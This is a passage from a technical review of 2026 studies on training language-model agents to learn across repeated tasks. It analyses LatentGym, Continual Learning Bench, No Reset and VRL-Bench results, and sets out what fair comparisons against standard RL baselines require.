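*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani et al., 2026) introduces seven text games built around latents that the experimenter knows and controls. In Number Guessing, the agent has to find a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. It plays ten games in a row and keeps the full record. The prompt gives the whole range, but the numbers always come from a small hidden set, such as 137 and 793.

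At first, the best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and takes about nine guesses on average. Once the agent notices that the same numbers keep coming up, it should try those first. If it knows the answer is one of three numbers, it can guess the middle one first and never needs more than two guesses.

A correct answer on guess $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$, and an agent that fails 30 times earns 0. An agent that uses binary search earns about 0.82 per game, and one that knows the set of three earns about 0.97. Learning the set adds only about 0.15, so a model that can't yet search reliably can gain more by learning to search.

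Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with GRPO in two ways. Cross-task RL, a form of multi-episode training, rewarded the model for its total over ten tasks with the same latent, while single-task RL rewarded it for each task separately. For each game, they trained one model with each method, on three latents. In the tests, every model played ten tasks in a row, and its prompt included its history and a hint that there might be a pattern.

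The table shows the total reward over ten tasks, out of a maximum of 10, and the rewards on the first and last tasks. The first-task rewards are calculated from the reported last-task rewards and percentage changes. In Word Ladder, the agent turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. In Secretary, it sees candidates one by one and has to accept the best.

| Game | Total: cross-task RL | Total: single-task RL | Total: untrained | First and last task: cross-task RL | First and last task: single-task RL | First and last task: untrained |
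|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Guessing | 5.78 | 3.36 | 2.23 | 0.36, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.22, 0.18 |
| Mastermind | 7.13 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.44 |
| Hangman | 6.48 | 5.53 | 3.47 | 0.62, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Word Ladder | 9.20 | 8.80 | 5.35 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Secretary | 7.60 | 7.07 | 4.58 | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.46 |
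| Wordle | 6.23 | 3.26 | 2.54 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.26 |

Cross-task RL had the highest total in every game. On average, it beat single-task RL by 39% and the untrained model by 99%.

Number Guessing gives the clearest evidence of learning. The two trained models did equally well on the first task, when neither had any history. By the last task, the cross-task model's reward had risen by 75% and the single-task model's had fallen by 11%, so the difference comes from how they handled their history.

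In four of the other five games, the cross-task model hardly improved over the sequence, with its reward rising by 0.06 or less. In Secretary, it rose by 0.15. The cross-task model led in Wordle mainly because the single-task model got much worse. Like ORBIT's baseline in Mastermind, the single-task model may have performed poorly when given a record of earlier games, which its training never included.

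A user could avoid that problem by clearing the single-task model's context before each game. If the model then kept scoring 0.62 in Wordle, its total would almost equal the cross-task model's. The same calculation for all six games reduces cross-task RL's average lead from 39% to about 17%, and most of the remaining lead comes from Number Guessing.

The cross-task models also trained on ten times as many task attempts per update (2,560 instead of 256). In Number Guessing, the extra training did not improve the model's performance on the first task, but it may have helped elsewhere. Even the cross-task model played Number Guessing badly, averaging 0.63 on the last task, while plain binary search would earn about 0.8 across the same latents. The limit of 256 tokens per reply left little room for reasoning and may have lowered its score.

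### New latents and new games

For each game, Mittal and colleagues then tested the models on a latent that was absent from training. Cross-task RL's total was on average 26% higher than single-task RL's and 55% higher than the untrained model's. Cross-task RL had no advantage in Secretary, where the new rule put the best candidate last. At least two of the three training rules had put the best candidate first or second, so the model may have learned to accept a candidate too early.

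A model may pick up an obvious latent without special training. When every Hangman word ended in "able", the untrained model's reward rose from 0.32 on the first task to 0.60 on the last.

In a harder test of transfer, models were trained on sequences from three games and tested on a fourth. On average, the trained models' totals were 14% higher than the untrained model's. But this test had no single-task RL baseline, so the gain could come from RL on text games in general rather than from training on sequences.

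The rewards within the sequences also suggest that little of this gain came from finding the latent. In Number Guessing, the average reward of the model trained on other games fell from 0.35 on the first task to 0.32 on the last, while the untrained model's fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Training seems to have helped the model handle a long record, even though it still didn't find the latent.

One model trained with cross-task RL on four games scored 19% higher on average than the models trained with cross-task RL on one game each. The four-game model had an advantage in this comparison, because the one-game models for Number Guessing and Hangman had apparently not trained on one of the two latents in the test. In Number Guessing, even single-task RL on four games reached a total of 6.73, compared with 6.28 for cross-task RL on that game alone. So the paper's conclusion that learning across tasks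 requires cross-task RL is too strong.

### One agent explores, another takes over

A higher reward late in a sequence can come from gathering more informative experience or from making better use of it. To separate the two, Mittal and colleagues let one agent play the first $K$ tasks and then gave its full record to another agent, which played the rest. They compared the rewards after the switch:

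$$R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B) = \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $A$ plays first, $B$ takes over, and $N$ is 10. Changing only $A$ measures the value of the experience gathered, and changing only $B$ measures how well an agent uses it.

In one Number Guessing test, the single-task model played the first four games, and each model then separately played the last six from that record. The cross-task model earned 29.5% more in those six games than the single-task model did. In the reverse test, the cross-task model played the first four games, and the single-task model earned 14.2% more when it continued from that record than when it continued from its own.

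The table gives the cross-task model's advantage in each role. The ranges cover switches after two, four, six and eight tasks, with either model in the other role.

| Game | Gathering experience | Using experience |
|---|---|---|
| Number Guessing | 0.7% to 17.4% | 13.0% to 30.1% |
| Hangman | 20.2% to 61.6% | 5.8% to 33.8% |
| Secretary | 8.6% to 39.9% | 12.1% to 32.7% |
| Word Ladder | −1.6% to 0.7% | 1.4% to 3.7% |

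Better use of experience thus explained most of the gain in Number Guessing, while gathering better experience usually mattered more in Hangman. One likely reason is that a better Hangman player solves more words, and each solved word is another example of the pattern. A model can therefore gather more useful experience just by playing well, without deliberately exploring.

General skill also affects the other role. This experiment used the models trained on four games. In Number Guessing, the cross-task model already scored about 17% higher on the first task, before it had any experience to use, so part of its 13% to 30% advantage after taking over may come from general skill. Giving both models an irrelevant record would help measure how much of the advantage comes from general skill.

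### Less feedback in training

Mittal and colleagues also varied the feedback the model received after each task. It saw only whether it had succeeded with standard feedback, and also saw the correct answer with fuller feedback. They trained models on four games and tested them with both kinds of feedback.

| Feedback in training | Total with fuller feedback in the test | Total with standard feedback in the test |
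|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 8.94 | 8.43 |
| Standard | 9.04 | 8.90 |

The models trained with standard feedback did better when the test did not reveal the answers. When the test revealed them, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A model that always sees the answer in training may come to rely on it, while one that sees only its results has to get the information from its own attempts. Each average covers six training runs, so this result is more reliable than most others in the study. But the test used the same games and latents as training, so the result shows transfer between kinds of feedback, not to new tasks.

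### Better at the start or better at learning?

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) reports results separately for each position in a sequence, which helps to distinguish learning from initial skill. In its game FrozenLake-Obscure, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The agent can see the map, but its four actions have neutral labels, and it doesn't know which label means up, down, left or right. The meanings stay the same across the four tasks in a sequence but change between sequences.

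After each task, the model writes a hint for the next one. A useful hint lists what each label means. The model carries over only the hint, so it has to work out the meanings and write them down correctly.

| Mean reward of Qwen3-8B | First task | Fourth task | Rise from first to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Change | +0.27 | +0.48 | +0.21 |

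The gain of 0.27 on the first task reflects better initial skill, since the model had no hint yet. If training had improved nothing else, the fourth-task reward would have risen by about the same amount. The remaining 0.21 of the fourth-task gain comes from better learning between tasks, so initial skill accounts for a little over half of that gain.

This calculation may understate the improvement in learning, because a model that starts at 0.45 has less room to improve than one that starts at 0.18. As a share of the reward it missed on the first task, the model's gain rose from 12% before training to 56% after training.

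However skilled the agent is, it risks failing the first task. If three of the four squares around it are holes, its first move fails 75% of the time unless it knows the labels. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks deliberately, warning that training on sequences may turn into ordinary single-task RL if a model can solve every task from scratch.

The training tasks also have to be balanced. If one label meant "right" in most sequences, the model could store that guess in its weights and ignore its hints. For a simple problem with two actions, Chen and colleagues prove that RL produces a policy that uses the context if the training tasks are balanced enough. Otherwise the model becomes biased toward the action that is more often correct.

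They also found that giving a whole sequence one combined reward, as in ORBIT and LatentGym, did not work in early tests on this game. Instead, they give each attempt the average reward of its own task and all later ones:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{S-j} \sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell$$

Here $S$ is the number of tasks, numbered from 0, and $r_\ell$ is the reward for task $\ell$. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds twice, its four attempts get credit of 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1. A hint gets credit for the tasks that come after it.

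The improvement carried over to larger maps and sequences of eight tasks. Rewards also rose in a simulated computer terminal that was not used in training, but the agent did no better on later tasks there than on earlier ones. This suggests better general skill or better use of information within a single task. Chen and colleagues note that the terminal tasks in a sequence are largely unrelated.

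A second experiment used Qwen3.6-27B and three simulated science and engineering problems, such as working out the equation behind a physical system from measurements. The trained model clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and came close to the larger Qwen3.8-Max. However, it had been trained on these kinds of problems, and the Qwen3.8 models ran with reasoning switched off or at low effort. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B did worse on later navigation tasks than on the first, so its own experience and hints hurt its performance.

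Both experiments show that training on sequences of tasks improves learning across tasks. But they don't show how much of that gain single-task RL would also have produced, because neither includes a model trained that way.

### How frontier models fail

Mittal and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their games without further training, and described three ways the models failed.

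They call the first "adaptation neglect". When the prompt did not mention a pattern, the models often treated each task as new. In one series, the number was always 592, 781 or 926. When 592 came up again in the ninth game, Claude had already found it three times, but still started from the middle of the range and needed ten guesses.

This failure barely lowered Claude's score. Its ten binary searches earned 8.38 out of 10, more than any of the trained Qwen models averaged in this game. Claude also had no particular reason to expect a pattern, since the rules allowed any number from 1 to 1,000. Even so, an agent that looks only for patterns it has heard about will miss most of what it could learn in a real job.

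In "adaptation breakdown", a model looks for a pattern but doesn't use it properly. Gemini noted that the nine earlier answers were all between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess in the tenth game was 5,365, the middle of the full range. In another series, it dropped binary search in favor of its own theory and raised its guess by one each time until it ran out of guesses.

"Adaptation miscalibration" means that extra information makes a model perform worse. In one version of Secretary, the best candidate came one place later in each round. GPT-4o earned 5.93 over ten rounds when given a vague hint, but with a fuller description of the pattern it earned only 2.21 because it kept accepting candidates too early. In a version of Number Guessing where the answers came from two separate ranges, GPT-4o roughly located both ranges, but twice ran out of guesses after making most of them outside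 the correct one.

These examples show that such failures happen, but five sequences per condition are too few to tell how often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also well behind current models.

### Newer models

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six kinds of professional work, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and gets a higher reward for using fewer queries. It should need fewer as it learns what the names mean. Halfway through, some of the names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard outdated knowledge.

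They ran each system once with its history and once without, and measured how much of the available improvement the history produced:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{history}} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}$$

With the full history in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 19.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2%, so all four models learned something from experience. Even a perfect learner would score below 100%, because no agent can know the latent from the start. But the models also made avoidable mistakes, such as keeping an early wrong belief despite contradictory feedback.

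Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than specialized memory systems. It outperformed most of the systems they tested, but Mem0, which retrieves selected memories, did equally well with GPT-5.4 (20.2%).

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. Some agents kept their conversation and files between problems, while others started afresh. Keeping this history helped all five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with a history scored an average of 24.0 points higher out of 100. By the end, the difference was 1.2 points, and three of the five models did no better with a history than without one.

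Kimi K3 submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier when it kept its history. This doesn't necessarily mean that it had learned a latent, since an agent can also start faster by reusing its old code. Qin and colleagues also gave agents written insights from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final solutions.

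The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels when given feedback and a second try. This score shows how hard the levels are, but it doesn't measure learning alone, because an agent can pass levels with skills it already has, and failing one level counts as failing all later ones.

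The newest models in these studies still have difficulty discovering hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) introduces 70 games whose rules and winning conditions the player has to work out over several levels. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt, but the hardest games were difficult for the best models. *Schema* (2026) reports that the games remain challenging for frontier models, based partly on tests with GPT-6 Astra, which won more games and lost fewer lives when a program helped it work out the rules.

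### Ordinary tasks in one long session

Most of these tests were built so that experience would be useful. In practice, an agent may work through a series of tasks with no planned connection between them, and its history can then hinder it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) had agents solve up to 40 tasks in one session, using an existing benchmark of personal-assistant tasks on a simulated phone and the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

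On sequences of related tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote less, partly because they reused scripts and knowledge from earlier tasks. Reuse also spread mistakes. For example, one agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and kept using it in later tasks without checking whether the list was complete.

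Froger and colleagues also trained Muse Glimmer-30B on sequences of six tasks that followed a long record of earlier work. Each task's reward included the results of later tasks. They compared this with single-task RL on the same data, which contained only assistant tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which was new to both models, working in one long session lowered the sequence-trained model's success rate by 6.0 points and the single-task model's by 21.9.

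The sequence-trained model also had the higher success rate in long sessions on all three test sets, so its smaller drop was not just due to a lower starting point. The training data had no planted latent, so this advantage need not come from discovering patterns. The model also checked its work more often, running 2.7 rounds of tests per software task compared with about 1.1 for the single-task model. As in LatentGym, training on sequences helped partly by reducing the harm from a long history.

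An agent can also keep updating its weights as new tasks arrive. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that do this with prompt-based ones, including GEPA, on benchmarks arranged in stages. Updating the prompt worked quickly at each stage but made the model worse on future tasks. RL on the new tasks was the best way to adapt to changed knowledge, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

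## What a fair comparison requires and when gains appear

### Four sources of one gain

The GiGPO model trained by Jiang and colleagues solved 41.6% of Sokoban puzzles with one attempt at each, while LaMer solved 55.9% with up to three. Four things could have produced this 14.3-point difference. LaMer may be better on a first attempt, and it also had more attempts. Its attempts may vary more, which makes a retry more likely to turn out differently. Finally, LaMer may learn from its failed attempts, which is the only one of the four that is in-context RL.

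The published success rates are enough to measure two of the four.

| Source | How to measure it | Points in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Better first attempts | LaMer's first attempt minus GiGPO's first attempt | 42.4 − 41.6 = 0.8 |
| More attempts | GiGPO within three attempts minus GiGPO's first attempt | 44.1 − 41.6 = 2.5 |
| More varied attempts | What two retries add for LaMer without its history, minus GiGPO's 2.5 | Unknown |
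| Learning from earlier attempts | LaMer within three attempts with its history, minus the same without it | Unknown |

Variety and learning together account for the remaining 11.0 points. To separate them, we need to know $X$, the percentage of puzzles that LaMer solves within three attempts when it can't read its history. Variety then contributes $X - 44.9$ points and learning contributes $55.9 - X$. If $X$ were 50%, for example, variety would contribute 5.1 points and learning 5.9.

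Jiang and colleagues did not run this test, but it would only require sampling the first episode three times, because LaMer starts every trial with an empty history.

### Why pass@k cannot show learning

If every puzzle gave LaMer the same 42.4% chance and its attempts were independent, its success rate within three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.424)^3 \approx 0.81$$

The same calculation for GiGPO, starting from 41.6%, gives about 80%. The actual figures are 55.9% and 44.1%. This shortfall doesn't mean the history did harm, because the puzzles differ in difficulty. If an agent that forgets everything solves puzzle $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its chance of solving that puzzle within three attempts is $1 - (1 - p_i)^3$. For a given first-attempt rate, the average of this chance across puzzles is highest when all the $p_i$ are equal and lowest when each is either 0 or 1. Such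 an agent that solves 42.4% of puzzles on the first attempt can therefore solve anywhere from 42.4% to 81% within three.

An agent that remembers nothing between attempts could also match LaMer's success rates of 42.4% within one attempt, 52.0% within two and 55.9% within three. It would always solve about 19% of the puzzles, never solve about 41%, and have a 59% chance per attempt on the other 40%. GiGPO's success rates fit an agent that always solves 34%, never solves 56%, and has a 75% chance per attempt on the other 11%. If both agents worked this way, LaMer's advantage would come only from having many more puzzles on which one attempt fails and another succeeds. LaMer may still have learned from its failures, but its pass@k figures in Sokoban aren't enough to establish that.

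The WebShop figures also fit a forgetful agent, but those for Minesweeper do not quite. Let $s_k$ be the share of boards that an agent first solves on attempt $k$. For a forgetful agent, whatever the mix of easy and hard boards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$s_2^2 \le s_1 s_3$$

LaMer solved 44.1% of the boards on the first attempt and another 22.3% on the second. An agent with the same results on those two attempts but no memory of them would solve at least another 11.3% on the third, whereas LaMer solved another 8.0%. This suggests that the history of earlier attempts changed LaMer's later ones. The evidence is weak because ruling out chance would take about 1,200 boards, and because the same pattern could appear if the history made the third attempt worse rather than the second one better.

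A history of earlier attempts can make later ones worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that a failed action in the context makes small models more likely to repeat it, so assuming that attempts are independent overestimates pass@3. The learning term in the table could therefore be negative.

The success rate in each episode is a better measure. If tasks are equally hard at every position in the sequence, this rate stays flat for an agent that forgets earlier episodes, so a reliable rise shows that the history helped. This measure requires the agent to continue after a success. Lin et al. and Mittal et al. both tested their agents that way, but a LaMer trial stops at the first success.

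### Retrying with an empty memory

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen models that learn through written notes with a control that had been missing, in which the agent retries without any text from its failures. All the methods share one recorded first attempt at each task, so differences in first attempts can't affect the comparison. If that attempt fails, each method gets up to five more under the same limits.

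The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts. MiniWoB consists of short tasks in a web browser. The playbook is an adapted version of Agentic Context Engineering. VEX² is Bai and colleagues' own method, in which a model lists alternative plans and divides the remaining attempts among them.

| Test and model | Retry without memory | Reflexion | Playbook | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
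| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 58.0% |

Learning from failures can clearly help. Reflexion gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano in WebShop (95% interval: 8 to 25). With GLM-4.7-FlashX, however, it did slightly worse than retrying with an empty memory. VEX² came out ahead in all six settings, although its two leads with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

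A comparison that lacks a no-memory control can credit reflection with gains that come from retrying alone. In a further test on 100 HotpotQA questions, an agent based on GPT-4o mini answered 36% correctly on its first attempt and 49% within five attempts when it read its reflections. The same agent reached 50% when it retried without memory, so the 13-point gain is not evidence that reflection helped. In Shinn and colleagues' original experiment, however, agents that retried without memory corrected none of their wrong answers, so the benefit of retrying alone has to be measured for each agent.

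The two agents also solved partly different tasks, despite their similar totals. Of 134 ALFWorld tasks, 15 were solved only by the agent with reflections and 13 only by the agent without memory. Hiding the reflections before a random quarter of the retries gave the highest score, 81.3%, compared with 76.1% when the agent always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. A wrong reflection can keep an agent repeating a bad approach, and an occasional retry without reflections lets it try another. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found similarly mixed results on single reasoning problems, where a few rounds of reflection sometimes raised the success rate from below 5% to nearly 100% and sometimes lowered it.

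### Equal attempts, tokens and training

An attempt that follows a history of earlier attempts uses more tokens than an independent one, because the model has to read that history and often also writes a reflection. A fair comparison should therefore set three attempts with a history against as many independent attempts as the same number of tokens allows.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison on two sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The baseline answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. None of the methods, which included Reflexion and Self-Refine, was reliably better than this baseline when given the same amount of compute. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, the method scored below the baseline. Under Reflexion, the smallest model marked every answer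 correct and so never retried.

No method in that study received feedback on whether its answers were right, so the result concerns self-criticism. An agent that receives a true reward could do better. *ReAPO* (2026) tested this case on AIME problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model made either independent attempts or pairs of attempts in which the second followed a checker's verdict on the first. Independent attempts did slightly better when the budget was very small. With a large budget, the pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts.

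A fair comparison also has to match training time. LaMer took about twice as long to train as GiGPO, so GiGPO could have run about twice as many updates in the same time. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether those extra updates would close the gap.

### The controls in three studies

The table sets out which controls LaMer, ORBIT and LatentGym included. "RL baseline" means the model with standard RL fine-tuning.

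| Control | LaMer | ORBIT | LatentGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, history withheld | No | No | No |
| RL baseline with its history | Yes, in an appendix, with reflections | Yes | Yes |
| RL baseline without its history | Yes | First episode only | First task only |
| How the RL baseline made later attempts | Independent retries at temperature 0.7 in the main results | Three episodes in a row at temperature 0.6 | Ten tasks in a row at temperature 0.7 |
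| False rewards | No | No | No |
| Equal attempts in training | Yes, 24 per task and update | Not stated | No, 2,560 against 256 per update |
| Equal tokens or training time | No, about twice the time | Not stated | No |
| First-attempt scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen tasks | New kinds of household task | Two new games | New latents, and new games without an RL baseline |
| Checkpoint fixed in advance | Not stated | Yes against RL, no across model sizes | No, chosen by validation score |

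The control in the first row matters most for LaMer, because its main results are pass@k figures. It is less necessary for ORBIT and LatentGym, because their scores rise from one episode or task to the next. Mittal and colleagues also swapped agents in the middle of a sequence, which shows how well each model uses the same record.

A long history can hurt a baseline trained on single episodes, as it apparently did in LatentGym's Wordle. A fair comparison therefore uses the baseline with or without history, whichever does better. Only LaMer's study provides both versions. Its GiGPO baseline does better with history in Sokoban and Minesweeper, and without it in WebShop.

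A fair comparison also requires choosing the sampling temperature carefully. In the Codex experiments, a higher temperature worked better when only one of many attempts had to succeed. Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 for all their evaluations. GiGPO's attempts varied little, so choosing a temperature suited to three attempts might raise its score with very little extra work.

Testing an agent with false rewards would be more informative in some designs than in others. A LaMer agent retries only after a failure, so it can infer that any earlier attempt failed without seeing the reward. ORBIT's agent also continues after successes, so flipping an episode's reported result could show whether the agent uses it, unless the agent can infer the true result from the rest of the record.

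Experimenters can ensure that the test tasks are new by collecting the training tasks first. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a set of 1,700 training tasks that predates several of the six test benchmarks, and its researchers checked every task for overlap with all six. Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score, as Mittal and colleagues did, is legitimate when the validation and test data are separate. Lin and colleagues did not keep them separate when they compared model sizes.

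### What standard RL achieves outside its training environment

A weak baseline can make a new method look good, so it helps to know how well standard RL fine-tuning transfers. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), and TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft). They averaged each model's score over eight attempts, and the model had no access to its other attempts.

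Transfer was strong within one environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on hard tasks. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often worked best.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others, while the 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3. Results varied widely around these averages. For the 7B model, scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairs of training and test environments. Training on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, since both environments reward precise search queries. Its largest drop was in WebShop after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on that list.

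In their analysis of failures, more than 10% of errors in every environment were cases of "confirmation bias", in which the agent trusted its first idea and did not check it against the feedback. Multi-episode training tries to address this weakness. In WebShop, mistakes about the current state or earlier events made up 4.3% of errors for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

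A developer who has access to the new environment can also train on it. When the 7B model was trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it reached 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed (from 86.5 to 86.3). Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, though it sometimes caused more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA.

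LaMer's new household tasks come from the environment it trained in. Standard RL also transfers well within that environment, so LaMer's 14 to 23-point lead there is over a strong kind of baseline. ORBIT's Maze and Mastermind are new environments, where standard RL normally gains little. A lead in those games is useful, but standard RL might do better in a game it could practise.

### When gains appear

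The positive results share several conditions, the first of which is that the task contains something hidden that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as the mines on a board, a secret code or an opponent's habits. Otherwise the agent can learn little from an early attempt. Sokoban is a partial exception because the whole board is visible, and the agent can learn only that a plan fails. LaMer's lead over GiGPO within three attempts was smallest in Sokoban, and variety among the attempts could explain much of that lead.

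The agent also needs more than one attempt, and the hidden part must stay the same between attempts. This happens in LaMer's environments because a reset restores the same task, and in LatentGym because a latent variable recurs.

Gains also tend to depend on a reliable signal of success. Mirzaei's results show that a model may gain little from reconsidering an answer when it doesn't know whether the answer was wrong. The search agent of Xiao and colleagues did improve without a reward at test time, but it could read new documents on each attempt, and its training had rewarded correct answers.

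The history also has to fit in the context, which is why ORBIT stops after three episodes. When a history doesn't fit, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest turns. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that an agent can look up some of the dropped facts again, but permanently loses what it saw only once or worked out for itself. Some programs also keep only the model's visible replies, which removes conclusions that appeared only in its reasoning.

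Finally, the task must leave room to improve. In LatentGym's Word Ladder, single-task RL already did so well that cross-task RL could add little. A task can also be too hard, because an agent that never gets near a solution can learn little from its failures.

Free resets are probably the hardest of these conditions to meet in deployment. An agent can retry a purchase in WebShop, but a second attempt doesn't undo a real order, a sent email or a deleted file. Reliable rewards are also scarce. Mirzaei cites a survey which found that reported gains from self-correction often depend on outside feedback that is missing in practice. Recurring structure is much more common, since an agent may work for months with the same codebase or customers. Software comes closest to meeting all the conditions, because a program can restore the files and run tests after each attempt, although passing the tests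 doesn't guarantee that the code does what the user wanted.

Standard RL fine-tuning should do as well or better when the agent has only one attempt. On the first attempt, LaMer trailed GiGPO by 5.6 points in WebShop and 7.9 in Minesweeper, but within three attempts it led the better version of GiGPO by 13.9 and 14.0 points. If some tasks allow three attempts and the rest allow one, LaMer solves more overall when more than about 29% of WebShop tasks or 36% of Minesweeper tasks allow three. This assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty, and any penalty would raise these thresholds.

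Standard RL also has the advantage when the hidden information is the same for every user and available in training, because the weights can store it, and when the agent can see everything it needs and lacks only skill. Multi-episode training is the better candidate when the hidden information varies by user or task, because training can't store it in the weights beforehand.
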